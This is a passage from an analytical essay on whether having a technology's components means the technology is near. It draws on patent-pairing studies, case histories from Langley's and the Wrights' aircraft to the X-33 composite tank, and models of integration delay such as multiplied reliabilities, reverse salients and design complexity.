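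Their best model had an AUC of 0.914, but the year in which the pair appeared gave 0.874 on its own and put slightly more pairs in the right group (86.9% against 86.8%). One reason is that a pair from 2018 had only four years of possible reuse before the data ended, so its curve was bound to look flat. When the researchers used only pairs with ten full years of data, and grouped them by their reuse in those first ten years, the AUC fell to 0.661 for the seven facts and 0.621 for the year alone. The study also left out every pair with fewer than 20 reuses, so a forecaster can learn from it how reuse tends to unfold among pairings that catch on, but not whether a new pairing will.

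Even if later methods could pick out new pairings almost perfectly, they would still only be predicting entries in a patent register. TechToken's predictions cover only two codes at a time, while many systems need several technologies at once, and each code covers a broad group of inventions. A patent also usually covers much less than a whole machine. Youn and colleagues point out that the Wright brothers' 1906 patent, titled "flying machine", was for a method of controlling an aircraft in flight. Applicants also don't have to show that an invention is reliable or affordable.

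The scores also don't show when two technologies will be combined. Fenoaltea and colleagues found that pairs of codes first combined in 2023 were already more similar in 2006, on average, than random pairs. Scores based on patents from 2006 to 2010 also predicted new pairings in later five-year periods about as well as those in 2011 to 2015, although that test was less strict because the models' training data included some of the later patents. Two technologies with a high score in 2006 could therefore have been first combined the next year or seventeen years later.

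## When has the claim been right, and when wrong?

Patent records show which technologies people combined, but not whether anyone who called a technology close was right. The best evidence for that is a forecast written down before the outcome was known. Each of the five systems below has at least one such forecast, along with some record of the components that existed at the time.

| System | What people said at the time | Which components existed | What turned out to be missing | How long it took |
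|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1897: flight is coming soon. 1901: only balance and steering remain | Light engines, unmanned flying models | Control, reliable wing data, a theory of propellers | Six years from the first statement, two from the second |
| Nuclear reactor | 1939: a chain reaction is almost certain in the immediate future | Uranium, graphite | Uranium and graphite of sufficient purity | Three years |
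| Moon landing | 1961: no breakthrough needed, landing possible in 1968–70 | Smaller rockets, a large engine in development | A big enough rocket, a lander, practice at joining spacecraft in orbit | Eight years |
| Notebook computer | 1972: within reach of current technology | Processor and memory chips, tape cassettes | A large flat screen, cheap enough memory | 11 to 38 years |
| Single-stage spaceplane | 1995: within reach. 1996: test vehicle to fly by 1999 | Small composite tanks, experience with wingless aircraft | A large composite fuel tank | Cancelled in 2001 without flying |

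### The aeroplane

In the 1890s Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had better grounds than almost anyone for thinking that flight was close. In May 1896 his unmanned steam-powered model, about four metres across the wings, flew roughly a kilometre over the Potomac River. The next year he wrote in McClure's Magazine that the "great universal highway overhead" would soon open. The War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person.

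Much of the effort went into the engine, which was excellent. Langley's assistant Charles Manly developed a petrol engine that produced 52 horsepower and weighed less than 100 kilograms. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine weighed about as much and produced 12 horsepower. But Langley's full-size aircraft was essentially an enlarged copy of the model, and structures become weaker relative to their weight as they are enlarged. If every dimension grows 3.5 times, roughly the ratio of the two wingspans, the weight grows 3.5³ or 43 times, while the cross-section of each strut grows only 3.5² or 12 times. Each strut then has to bear about 3.5 times the stress.

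Langley's team catapulted the aircraft off a houseboat on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and it fell into the river both times. Langley blamed the launching gear, while many later engineers have suspected the structure. Even if the aircraft had held together, it would still have been hard to control, because Manly, the pilot, had no practice in flying and no way to roll the aircraft to keep its wings level.

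Wilbur Wright had made a more careful version of the building-blocks claim in September 1901, naming the component that was still missing. In a lecture to the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago, he divided the problem into building wings, generating and applying power, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. He thought people had already solved the first two to some extent. Once they had worked out balance and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

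He was too optimistic about the other two. The brothers' 1901 glider had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested up to 200 miniature wings and replaced the tables with their own data. In 1902 they made between 700 and 1,000 flights in a new glider, and learned to control it by twisting the wings and turning a rudder. They had also expected to borrow a theory of propellers from shipbuilders, but found none they could use and spent months working out their own.

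By then the Wrights could calculate that they needed about eight horsepower, so a mediocre engine was enough. No manufacturer would supply one, so their mechanic Charles Taylor built it in about six weeks. They flew on 17 December 1903, nine days after Langley's second failure. Their longest flight that day lasted 59 seconds, and they didn't have an aeroplane that could stay up for half an hour until 1905. Potter dated a light enough engine to around 1880, so by 1903 the lack of a better engine was not what was delaying flight.

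Langley's failures also misled people into thinking flight was far away. After the first one, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years.

### The first nuclear reactor

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, in Berlin in December 1938. Within months physicists in Paris and New York had shown that fission releases neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had helped draft. According to the letter, it was "almost certain" that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium could be achieved "in the immediate future".

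Both main materials were already on sale. Potters and glassmakers used uranium compounds as colouring, and industry used graphite for electrodes. A reactor of this type needs graphite to slow neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium. But electrode makers had no reason to care how many neutrons their graphite absorbed, and it contained traces of boron, which absorbs them strongly.

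The effect of such impurities shows up in a single number, k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After n generations, one fission has led to

kⁿ

fissions. If k is 0.87, then 1,000 fissions dwindle to about 250 after ten generations, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1 or more, it sustains itself. Material that is almost pure enough therefore gives no chain reaction at all. According to Henry Smyth's official history of 1945, Enrico Fermi's group obtained a k of 0.87 from its first large test assembly in 1941. By July 1942, with purer materials, the figure was 1.007.

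German physicists could also have said truthfully that graphite was available. But Walther Bothe measured a sample in 1941 and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because the sample contained impurities he did not know about. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce, and never achieved a chain reaction.

Fermi's reactor started up at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942, three years and four months after Einstein's letter. The group had calculated the necessary size from measurements on smaller assemblies, and Fermi correctly predicted that the 57th layer would be enough. The reactor ran at half a watt. The letter had also mentioned "vast amounts of power", which took much longer. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho generated enough electricity to light four bulbs.

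### Apollo

In January 1961 NASA asked a committee under George Low, one of its spaceflight managers, how long a Moon landing would take and how much it would cost. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the programme, the committee reported on 7 February that a landing would require no major technological breakthroughs or crash programme. It estimated that, with enough funding, astronauts could land between 1968 and 1970 for about $7 billion.

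No human had yet been in space. The committee calculated that a landing required a rocket able to send 27 to 36 tonnes out of Earth's gravity. The Saturn C-2, the rocket in NASA's budget request, would be able to send only 7 or 8 tonnes, and its large hydrogen-burning second stage did not exist yet. In an early assessment, NASA expected C-2 tests to begin in about 1965 and questioned whether 16 flights would be enough to prove the rocket safe for people. So the committee was claiming that engineers knew how to develop the components, not that all of them already existed.

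The committee was right about the date, since Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, but wrong about the design. It had considered flying straight to the Moon on a huge rocket called Nova, or refuelling several C-2s in Earth orbit. In 1962 NASA chose instead to send one spacecraft into lunar orbit, with a small lander that would go down to the surface and return to the spacecraft. This needed much less weight at launch, and NASA never built Nova or the C-2.

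The committee's cost estimate was also too low. NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, or 3.6 times the estimate, though the two figures may not be fully comparable because the committee assumed NASA would develop the big rockets anyway. Other estimates from the time were higher. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's departing head, Keith Glennan, expected $15 billion, and his successor, James Webb, told Congress in April 1961 that Apollo would cost $20 billion to $40 billion. At the peak in the mid-1960s, about 400,000 people worked on Apollo, and NASA received more than 4% of federal spending.

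Money also affected the date. In March 1961 Robert Seamans, who ran NASA's daily operations, told Webb that extra funding could bring the first landing forward from 1973 to 1970. In May President Kennedy asked Congress for a landing within the decade. According to *Project Planning and Contracting*, another NASA committee thought in June that a first attempt in 1967 was "not unreasonable", but only with a determined national effort.

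Plenty still went wrong in the Apollo program. In 1962, pressure waves inside the F-1, the engine for the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, destroyed an engine on the test stand. No theory was good enough to tell engineers how to prevent the waves, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the fuel injector until the resulting waves died out by themselves. This took about 2,000 full-scale tests. In January 1967, a fire during a launch pad rehearsal killed three astronauts, and NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. On the Saturn V's second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly and two engines shut down early.

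None of these problems required new science, so the committee was right about breakthroughs. Whether the F-1 needed an "invention" is more debatable, because thousands of tests that ended in a new injector could count as either invention or ordinary engineering.

### The Dynabook

In *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (1972), Alan Kay of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described the Dynabook, a notebook-sized computer that children would use to read, write, draw and program. He wrote that giving one to every child and parent was "within the reach of current technology", but he also told readers to treat the paper as science fiction.

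Kay's claim about the Dynabook's building blocks was unusually detailed. The device was to weigh less than 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms), show at least 4,000 print-quality characters, store a million characters on removable tape and cost about $500. Kay allowed $294 for 21 chips at $14 each: one processor, 16 for memory and four to control input and output.

The memory chips did not exist yet. Each had to hold about 8,000 bits, and the largest that any company had announced held 4,096. At the price Kay expected for that chip, 0.35 cents per bit, the memory alone would have cost

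16 × 8,192 × $0.0035 = $459,

which is about twice the $224 he had allowed for it. The $294 also left out the screen, tape drive, battery and case. A terminal with a processor chip, keyboard, screen and two cassette drives then sold for about $6,000. But memory was getting cheaper quickly, so Kay had good reason to expect that this gap would close.

The screen was harder to forecast. Kay wanted a liquid crystal display of about 1,024 by 1,024 points that used little power and was readable outdoors. Nobody had built one even half as wide. Kay recalls in his *Afterword*, written 41 years later, that the idea of a notebook computer came partly from a flat screen he saw in 1968. It was one inch square and had 16 by 16 points, so the Dynabook's screen needed about 4,000 times as many.

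Kay openly listed the paper's three main "handwaves": the screen, the price, and how much a machine with so little memory could do by itself, which nobody had simulated.

How long the Dynabook took depends on which of its specifications must be met. Kay's group had an "Interim Dynabook" by 1975 and tried it with children, but this was the Alto, a computer whose processor filled a cabinet under a desk. Tandy's Model 100, released in 1983, weighed about 1.4 kilograms and cost about $1,100, or slightly less than $500 in 1972 dollars. It met Kay's targets for weight and price, but its screen showed 320 characters instead of the 4,000 he specified. Apple's 2010 iPad had a 1,024 by 768 pixel screen, weighed about 0.7 kilograms and cost $499. It also had an on-screen touch keyboard, which Kay had suggested as an option in 1972.

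The paper therefore described the eventual product very well but was a poor guide to when it would arrive. Someone who read "within the reach of current technology" as a promise that it would arrive in the 1970s would have been wrong even about the cheapest version.

### The X-33

A single-stage launcher would fly to orbit and back in one piece, whereas ordinary rockets drop their empty stages on the way up. In *Lifting Body*, Lockheed Martin engineers Baumgartner and Elvin (1995) judged that the technology for a reusable one was "within reach" because of advances since the Space Shuttle. The National Academies noted at the time that knowledgeable people disagreed about whether such a launcher was feasible.

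In July 1996 NASA picked Lockheed Martin to build the X-33, a half-size test vehicle that would fly fast and high without reaching orbit. According to NASA's *Lockheed Martin Selected to Build X-33* (1996), it would first fly by March 1999 and make at least fifteen flights by the end of that year. The Minnesota Daily's *NASA chooses wedge-shaped spaceship for 21st century* (1996) reported that the full-size vehicle, VentureStar, would follow in 2006 or 2007. The journalist Tim Furniss quoted NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, as saying, "We're not going to wait a decade."

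The rocket equation shows why the components had to be so good. If a rocket must gain a speed Δv, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance, and its exhaust leaves at speed vₑ, then

mass on reaching orbit ÷ mass at launch = e^(−Δv ÷ vₑ).

For a hydrogen-fuelled rocket, Δv is about 9.2 kilometres per second and vₑ averages about 4.3, so only about 12% of the launch mass reaches orbit, including the tanks, engines, heat shield and payload. Baumgartner and Elvin worked with the same 12% limit. Their design weighed 77 tonnes empty and was meant to carry at least 11 tonnes to the space station. Each 1% increase in empty weight would therefore reduce that payload by about 7%.

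Vehicles nearly always gain weight as engineers fill in the details. The National Research Council's *Reusable Launch Vehicle* (1995) warned that growth of 20% to 25% is typical early in a design, but NASA's programme allowed for at most 15%. If VentureStar's weight had grown by 25%, the excess over that allowance would have used up about two-thirds of its payload to the space station. The council also found that the planned engines had to produce more than 75 times their own weight in thrust at sea level, while the best existing engine produced 51 times its weight.

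This is why the designers wanted hydrogen tanks made of carbon-fibre composite, which is lighter than metal. They had some grounds for confidence, because a small test rocket, the DC-XA, was already flying with composite tanks, and pilots had flown wingless aircraft of a similar shape more than 200 times. But the test tanks in the council's review were 8 feet (2.4 metres) across, and the council cautioned that making full-scale tanks five times larger might be difficult. The council did not examine how the components would work together in a vehicle. Baumgartner and Elvin conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated every aspect of composites for such a vehicle.

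By the summer of 1999, all three of the X-33's main new technologies were in trouble. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, described the problems in *Space Transportation* (1999). Layers had come apart in a fuel tank and in an engine part, and many heat-shield panels had failed inspection. The first flight had slipped by 16 months. Managers still expected to show that large composite hydrogen tanks were feasible.

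In November 1999 NASA tested one of the tanks on the ground. It measured about 4 by 6 by 8.5 metres and had several lobes so that it would fit inside the vehicle. Its walls had a honeycomb core glued between two composite skins. The tank held when engineers filled it with liquid hydrogen at −253°C and applied the loads of flight. About 15 minutes after they drained it, part of the outer skin and core tore away from the inner skin.

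Reeder (2012), in *X33 Hydrogen Tank Failure*, sets out the most probable cause:

1. Tiny cracks opened in the inner skin and let hydrogen into the core.
2. The cold core also drew in nitrogen from outside the tank, because the gas condensed there and made room for more.
3. As the tank warmed, the trapped hydrogen and nitrogen expanded and pushed the skins apart.
4. The glue was weaker than the design called for, which the engineers knew before the test.
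5. A strip of plastic tape about three inches long, left in the wall during manufacture, had kept the core from bonding to the inner skin at one spot.

The investigators' calculations did not predict a failure when they used average values for the pressure and the strength of the glue. A failure became plausible only when they allowed for how much both varied from place to place. The investigators also found that cracks through every layer of the skin required cold and mechanical load together, so a test with only one of the two would have been falsely reassuring.

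Some NASA and Lockheed staff had worried about the design beforehand. Li (2001) told Congress in *Space Transportation* that people with experience of composites had raised concerns, but that Lockheed Martin's agreement with NASA did not require it to act on them. The company later offered to switch to aluminium tanks and asked NASA for about $200 million more. NASA (2001) refused, saying that composite technology had not been mature enough for such a tank and that flying the X-33 was no longer worth the cost. By then NASA had spent $912 million and Lockheed Martin had committed $357 million.

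The tank was one of several reasons the programme ended. Reeder notes that the engines had major problems and the commercial case had weakened, because the spread of mobile phone masts had reduced demand for satellite phones. He thinks the project could have continued with metal tanks or a repaired composite design. The X-33 was not going to orbit, so it could have flown with heavier tanks, but those flights would have shown much less about whether VentureStar could work.

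Even after the X-33 was cancelled, SpaceNews reported that a NASA official thought a single-stage reusable launcher was achievable within ten years with proper funding, but none appeared. NASA successfully tested a composite hydrogen tank 5.5 metres across in 2014, fifteen years after the X-33's tank failed. But by 2017 SpaceX was reflying the first stages of a two-stage rocket with metal tanks, so reusable launchers arrived without the composite tank that the X-33 had needed.

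### What separates the cases

If we count the forecasts about the aeroplane, the reactor and Apollo as right and the other two as wrong, three of the five were right. We can't estimate a general success rate from this, because these are famous cases chosen for this comparison, not drawn at random. Even in a random sample of five, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The cases can still suggest what to look for in a forecast.

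Having an explicit list of components does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Kay's list was the most detailed, and the X-33's builders also knew exactly which technologies they needed. The lists were useful because they let people identify the weak component in advance. Wilbur Wright identified control, Kay the screen, and the National Research Council the difficulty of making larger tanks. These warnings can seem more impressive in hindsight than they were, since the council also worried about many things that did not cause the X-33 to fail, such as waterproofing the heat shield. Still, the caveats in these documents were more useful than the conclusions.

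Tests at the required performance are a better guide to whether a technology is close than the existence of its building blocks. The Wrights flew a piloted glider nearly as large as their aeroplane before they added an engine, while Langley relied on a model less than a third the size of his. Fermi's group measured k, the neutron multiplication factor, with the materials that would go into the reactor. For the Dynabook's screen and the X-33's tank, the evidence came from much smaller versions. Apollo is an exception, because it succeeded even though most of what it needed was untested or did not exist in February 1961.

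A physical theory of the whole system helps explain why the Apollo forecast succeeded anyway. Low's committee could use the laws of motion and the rocket equation to work out what the rocket had to lift before anyone had designed it. Fermi's group could likewise calculate the size of a working reactor from measurements on smaller ones. The X-33's designers knew from the same rocket equation that they had almost no weight to spare, but they had no theory that predicted exactly how a large composite tank would behave. The National Research Council pointed out that the laws for scaling up a structure are seldom known exactly, so engineers have to test their predictions at each size.

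The margin for error may therefore matter as much as the theory. The Wrights' engine produced about 50% more power than they had calculated they needed. Once k was above 1, Fermi's group could compensate for escaping neutrons by building a larger reactor. Enlarging a single-stage launcher is not as easy a remedy, because a larger vehicle also needs larger tanks.

Apollo had enough money to continue despite unexpected problems. It cost several times the Low committee's estimate, but separate teams kept working on the engines, the spacecraft and the lander at the same time. Lockheed Martin's plan to finish the X-33 would have raised its cost by about 45%, from $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion, and NASA had no reserve to pay its share. According to Li, NASA's original cost estimate for the X-33 had assumed that the necessary technology would be available on schedule, so the budget depended on the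 parts claim being true.

Money does not make up for working on the wrong problem. Langley had $50,000 from the War Department alone, while the Wrights estimated that they spent less than $1,000. A forecaster also can't always know whether a project will be funded. Low's committee made its dates conditional on funding, and when it reported, Kennedy had been president for less than three weeks and had not yet decided to go to the Moon. Someone who accepted every technical judgement in the report would still have had to guess whether Congress would pay for it.

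## Why can joining working parts take so long?

Even when joining the parts is ordinary engineering, a list of them is a poor guide to how long it will take. Some of the delay comes from the number of things that can go wrong, which grows much faster than the number of parts. The rest comes from what engineers don't know until they put the parts together.

### Interfaces multiply

An interface is the point where two components exchange force, heat, material, power or information. In a system of n parts, each part could have an interface with n − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives up to

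n(n − 1) ÷ 2

interfaces. Ten parts have up to 45 and 100 parts have up to 4,950, so ten times as many parts can mean 110 times as many interfaces. Real systems have far fewer, since a car's door handle has no effect on its exhaust. But engineers have to find out which pairs matter, and parts that never touch can still disturb each other through heat or vibration.

One bad interface between working parts can make a whole system fail. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 partly because one technology used metric units and another used English units. Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues (2009), in *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition*, point out that engineers had evaluated the two technologies independently.

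Designers reduce the number of interfaces by grouping parts into modules. Suppose they divide 100 parts into ten modules of ten, and each module connects to the others as if it were a single part. Each module then has up to 45 interfaces inside it, or 450 in all, and there are up to 45 more between modules. The total is 495, a tenth of the original number. A team can also change the inside of its module without consulting the other teams, as long as the interface stays the same.

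Physics limits how far designers can keep a machine's parts from disturbing one another. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) summarises the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can waste some of it by connecting components in a way that transfers little power between them. Each component then hardly disturbs its neighbours. The same approach would make a powerful machine too inefficient, and such a machine also produces more heat and other side effects. Limits on weight and space also push designers to give one component several jobs, which makes the parts even more interdependent.

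In the lecture slides *Assumptions and Biases*, Whitney (2006) therefore tells students to test parts separately and then together, because models and simulations leave out some of what matters. The cracks in the X-33's fuel tank, for example, formed only under cold and load together.

### Reliabilities multiply

If a system needs all of its parts to work, and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs. With 100 parts that each work 99% of the time, the system works

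0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

or 37% of the time. Someone could truthfully say that every part of this system works 99 times out of 100, and the system would still fail nearly two times out of three.

| Reliability of each part | System of 10 parts | System of 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Progress can therefore be hard to see from outside. If engineers cut each part's failure rate from 10% to 5%, their 100-part system still works less than 1% of the time. A later cut from 1% to 0.1% takes the system from mostly failing to mostly working.

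In *As We May Think* (1945), the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a Pharaoh who had complete plans for a car and understood them. Making the thousands of parts would have strained the resources of the kingdom, and the car "would have broken down on the first trip to Giza". If 3,000 parts all had to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of lasting the trip, the car would have had only a 5% chance of arriving. For a 90% chance, each part could fail no more than about once in 28,000 trips.

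Bush thought that interchangeable parts had solved this problem by his time. He marvelled that factories made delicate radio tubes by the hundred million, and that people tossed them about in packages, plugged them into sockets and found that they worked. Manufacturing on this scale helps with reliability as well as cost, because a workshop that makes ten parts is very unlikely to see a fault that occurs once in 28,000.

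The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication to explain differences in wages and output. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named the theory after the seals that malfunctioned in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In his model, expected output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

where each q is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a worker does one of the n tasks. Because the terms multiply, improving one task is worth more when workers do the others well. Kremer was writing about economies and did not measure how long inventions take, but the same logic applies to a machine. A perfect engine adds little to an aircraft that its pilot can't control.

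The model assumes that mistakes are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality, so two mediocre chefs cannot do the work of one good one. Engineers can often replace quality with quantity. If they install two copies of a 99% reliable part and need only one to work, both fail only once in 10,000 times. A system of 100 such pairs works 99% of the time, compared with 37% for 100 single parts. These figures depend on the copies failing independently. Challenger's booster joints each had a second O-ring as a backup, but both O-rings were exposed to the same cold. Spare copies also add weight, cost and interfaces.

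Inspection and repair help too. Kremer discusses production in stages, where workers can spot a mistake before wasting more effort on a defective item. His example is Rembrandt, who painted the face and hands only if an assistant had done an acceptable job on the rest of the figure.

Suppose that making something takes 100 steps, and each step goes right 99% of the time. If workers discover mistakes only at the end and have to start again, they need about 273 steps on average for each good product. If they notice a mistake at once but have to scrap the item, they need 173. If they can redo just the faulty step, they need 101. Small failure rates therefore compound most seriously when nobody can check or repair the system along the way, as with a spacecraft after launch.

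### Requirements conflict

A part can meet its own target and still make another part fail. In the 1970s, carmakers began to use a stronger steel that allowed thinner and lighter body panels. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes a company that used its usual methods to design a bonnet from the new steel. In tests, the bonnet shook in resonance with the engine. The methods had worked well with the old steel, although nobody quite knew why.

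A likely reason is that stronger steel is hardly any stiffer than ordinary steel. A flat panel's bending stiffness depends on the cube of its thickness, so a panel 20% thinner keeps only 0.8³, or 51%, of its stiffness. Its natural frequency is also about 20% lower, which may be closer to the engine's. The designers could have met every target for strength and weight without noticing these changes.

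Fixing such a conflict often creates another. Basnet and Magee give the example of enlarging a mechanical part to make it stiffer, which also makes it heavier. The parts that carry it may then have to be stronger, and so heavier, themselves. If each extra kilogram requires r kilograms of extra material elsewhere, and that material requires more in turn, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r).

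If each added kilogram requires r more kilograms of strengthening, one added kilogram becomes two in total when r is 0.5, and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the additions never end, and no amount of strengthening gives a workable design. Heat and electrical power can grow in the same way when one part's extra demand increases the demands of others. Even when the total increase is modest, each change can make several teams redo work they thought they had finished.

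### Knowing the parts is different from knowing how they fit

In 1973 the American company Kasper Instruments tried to add a feature to a machine it already made very well, the photolithographic aligner. Aligners help make computer chips by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. In older "contact" aligners, the mask touched the wafer, which could cause damage or contamination. Kasper's new model could also hold the mask slightly above the wafer, which is called proximity alignment.

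Customers rarely used Kasper's proximity alignment feature because it did not work well. Canon then built a proximity aligner that, according to Henderson and Clark, had the same components and functions but performed much better. Chipmakers widely adopted proximity alignment only with Canon's machine in the late 1970s, several years after Kasper's first attempt.

Henderson and Clark explain the difference by separating knowledge of components from knowledge of how they work together, which they call "architectural knowledge". The important component was the mechanism that set the gap between mask and wafer. In a contact aligner, it only had to keep them apart while the machine lined them up, so its accuracy hardly mattered. In a proximity aligner, it had to hold them exactly parallel and the right distance apart during the exposure. How well it did this depended as much on its connections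 to the rest of the machine as on its own design.

Kasper's experience made the problem harder to see. When customers complained, the company blamed their errors in processing the wafers, because it believed such errors had caused most problems with its contact aligners. Its engineers examined Canon's machine and concluded that it was "merely a copy" of their own.

The same thing happened repeatedly in this industry. Henderson and Clark gathered sales and development costs for every aligner project from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than 100 people. They identified four changes in how the components fitted together, each of which left the core technologies largely the same. Each time, a newcomer took the lead:

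| Type of aligner | Leading company | Its share of sales | Previous leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% | – |
| Proximity | Canon | 67% | Under 1% |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer | 78% | 21% |
| First stepper | GCA | 55% | 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon | 70% | 12% |

The shares cover all sales of each type up to 1986, when the second type of stepper was still new. A company's structure can contribute to the problem. GCA had organised its engineers by component, so few of them were responsible for how components interacted, and they struggled to understand why Nikon's machine was better.

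This is good evidence that skilled companies can have the right components and still fail to combine them, but it comes from one industry, which Henderson and Clark chose partly because it offered several examples. They also already knew which companies had won when they judged which changes were architectural. Kasper had other troubles, including frequent changes of management, and its gap-setting mechanism was not accurate enough, which was partly a component problem. Newcomers succeeded each time, so the delay was not the same for everyone. Forecasters should therefore be careful about assuming that the company with the best components is closest to the finished system. Xerox, for example, invented the core technologies of plain-paper copying but took almost eight years to produce a small copier that could compete with its rivals'.

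### Assembly reveals missing parts

Thomas Edison had a practical light bulb in October 1879. According to ETHW, an online history of engineering, he and his associates also had to develop a suitable circuit, a constant-voltage dynamo, junction boxes, underground conduit, fuses, insulation, meters, light fixtures and switches. American Heritage reports that by the summer of 1880 his factory was making a thousand bulbs a day, which sat on the shelves because there were no buyers yet. His first central power station in New York began serving customers in September 1882, almost three years after the bulb.

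Edison had realised from the start that he would need a whole system, but this need would have surprised anyone who thought that only the bulb was missing.

The historian Thomas Hughes called a component that lags behind the others and holds back the whole system a "reverse salient". He took the term from a lecture on the First World War battle of Verdun, where it described a German bulge into the French line. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, a 1980s interview in American Heritage, Hughes gave as examples the short life of Edison's early filaments and the software available for the Apple Macintosh, which lagged behind its hardware.

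A reverse salient is a part that holds back a system whose other parts are advancing. Hughes stressed that people can recognise one only by looking at the whole system, because a part is behind only in relation to the others. Tests of separate components can therefore miss it. The Wright brothers, for instance, discovered that they lacked a theory of propellers only after they had largely solved control.

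Finding such problems one at a time also makes them slower to solve. Suppose a system has five problems, each of which takes a team one year. If all five are known at the start, five teams can solve them in a year. If teams can find each problem only after solving the one before, the work takes five years, however many teams there are.

The missing part can be political or financial rather than technical. Nervous town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years, according to American Heritage. Shields (2007), in *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems*, notes that Hughes's examples of reverse salients include a lack of money and political opposition as well as technical problems. A term this broad could cover almost any delay, so Shields proposes limits. To count, a problem must arise in an expanding system, be visible to people who could fix it, block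 an important goal, and be specific to that system. A general shortage of capital would not count because it isn't specific to one system.

The idea is easier to apply to history than to a forecast. Historians know which problem held a system back and when someone solved it. A forecaster can reasonably expect that some parts are missing from the list, but can't name or count them. Solving a problem that holds a system back also doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the solution may lead to a competing system instead.

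### A model of linked components

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled how quickly a design improves when its components depend on one another. Each component has a cost, and changing one component affects d costs: its own and those of d − 1 others. The model repeats three steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the components it affects.
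3. Keep the change if the total cost of that group falls, and otherwise discard it.

After many attempts, t, the cost of the whole design is proportional to

t^(−α), where α = 1 ÷ (γ × d*).

Here γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. The design complexity d* equals d when every component affects the same number of components. A larger d* makes α smaller, so the cost falls more slowly.

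Linked components improve slowly because several random draws have to turn out well at once. Suppose that new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that every component now costs 0.1. An independent component improves on one attempt in 10, two linked components on one in 50, and three on about one in 220. Once each component's cost has fallen to 0.01, the chances are one in 100, one in 5,000 and about one in 220,000, respectively. Improvements become rarer as any design gets better, but this happens much faster when the components are linked.

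With γ equal to 1, the formula gives these long-run rates:

| Components affected by each change | Cost after doubling the attempts | Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% of the previous cost | 2 times |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times |
| 5 | 87% | 32 times |
| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times |

The total number of parts does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, although having more parts makes the slow initial period longer. In the long run, a machine with 1,000 parts in small independent groups can improve faster than one with ten parts that all affect each other, which is another reason to use modules.

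When some components have more links than others, the component that is hardest to improve determines how fast the whole design improves. A component can improve through a change to itself or to any other component that affects it, and the easiest route is the one that changes the fewest components at once. Each component has its own smallest number, and d* is the largest of these. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, the cost of the design stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, so a long stall is weak evidence that the design will never improve.

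Engineers do not try changes at random, as the model assumes, and they can redesign the links, which the model keeps fixed. The model also describes how a design gets cheaper or better, which is not quite the same as how long it takes to get a first working example. It is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting dates.

Basnet and Magee tested the prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They estimated how strongly each technology's components interact by counting six word stems, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", in its 100 most-cited patents. Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the inverse count accounts for about 31% of the variation in the rate.

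That is moderate support, based on an indirect measure. In a sample of patents the researchers read closely, the six words referred to an interaction 72% to 98% of the time, depending on the word. But a technology might improve slowly for some other reason, which might lead its inventors to write more about problems.

### When integration is fast

In the model, progress depends on the number of attempts, so the time needed depends on how long each attempt takes. If each change to a design affects three components and 100 attempts have already been made, halving the design's cost takes another 700. That is 70 days at ten attempts a day, but 58 years at one a month. Cheap trials therefore matter most when the components are strongly linked. The Wrights could make hundreds of glider flights in a year, whereas the X-33's builders had only a few very expensive tanks.

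Trials also have to give quick and clear feedback. The tests of Philips's prize-winning LED bulb were slow partly because it takes a long time to confirm that a product is long-lasting. Quick feedback can still mislead. Kasper heard its customers' complaints early, but blamed the wrong cause and so learned little from them.

Standard interfaces save work because someone has already worked out how to connect the parts. An LED bulb fits the old light socket, and a telephone maker could replace an analogue dialling device with a digital one without redesigning the rest of the phone. This works only if the new system needs the same connections as the old one. Kasper kept much of its old arrangement of parts when the new aligner needed a different one.

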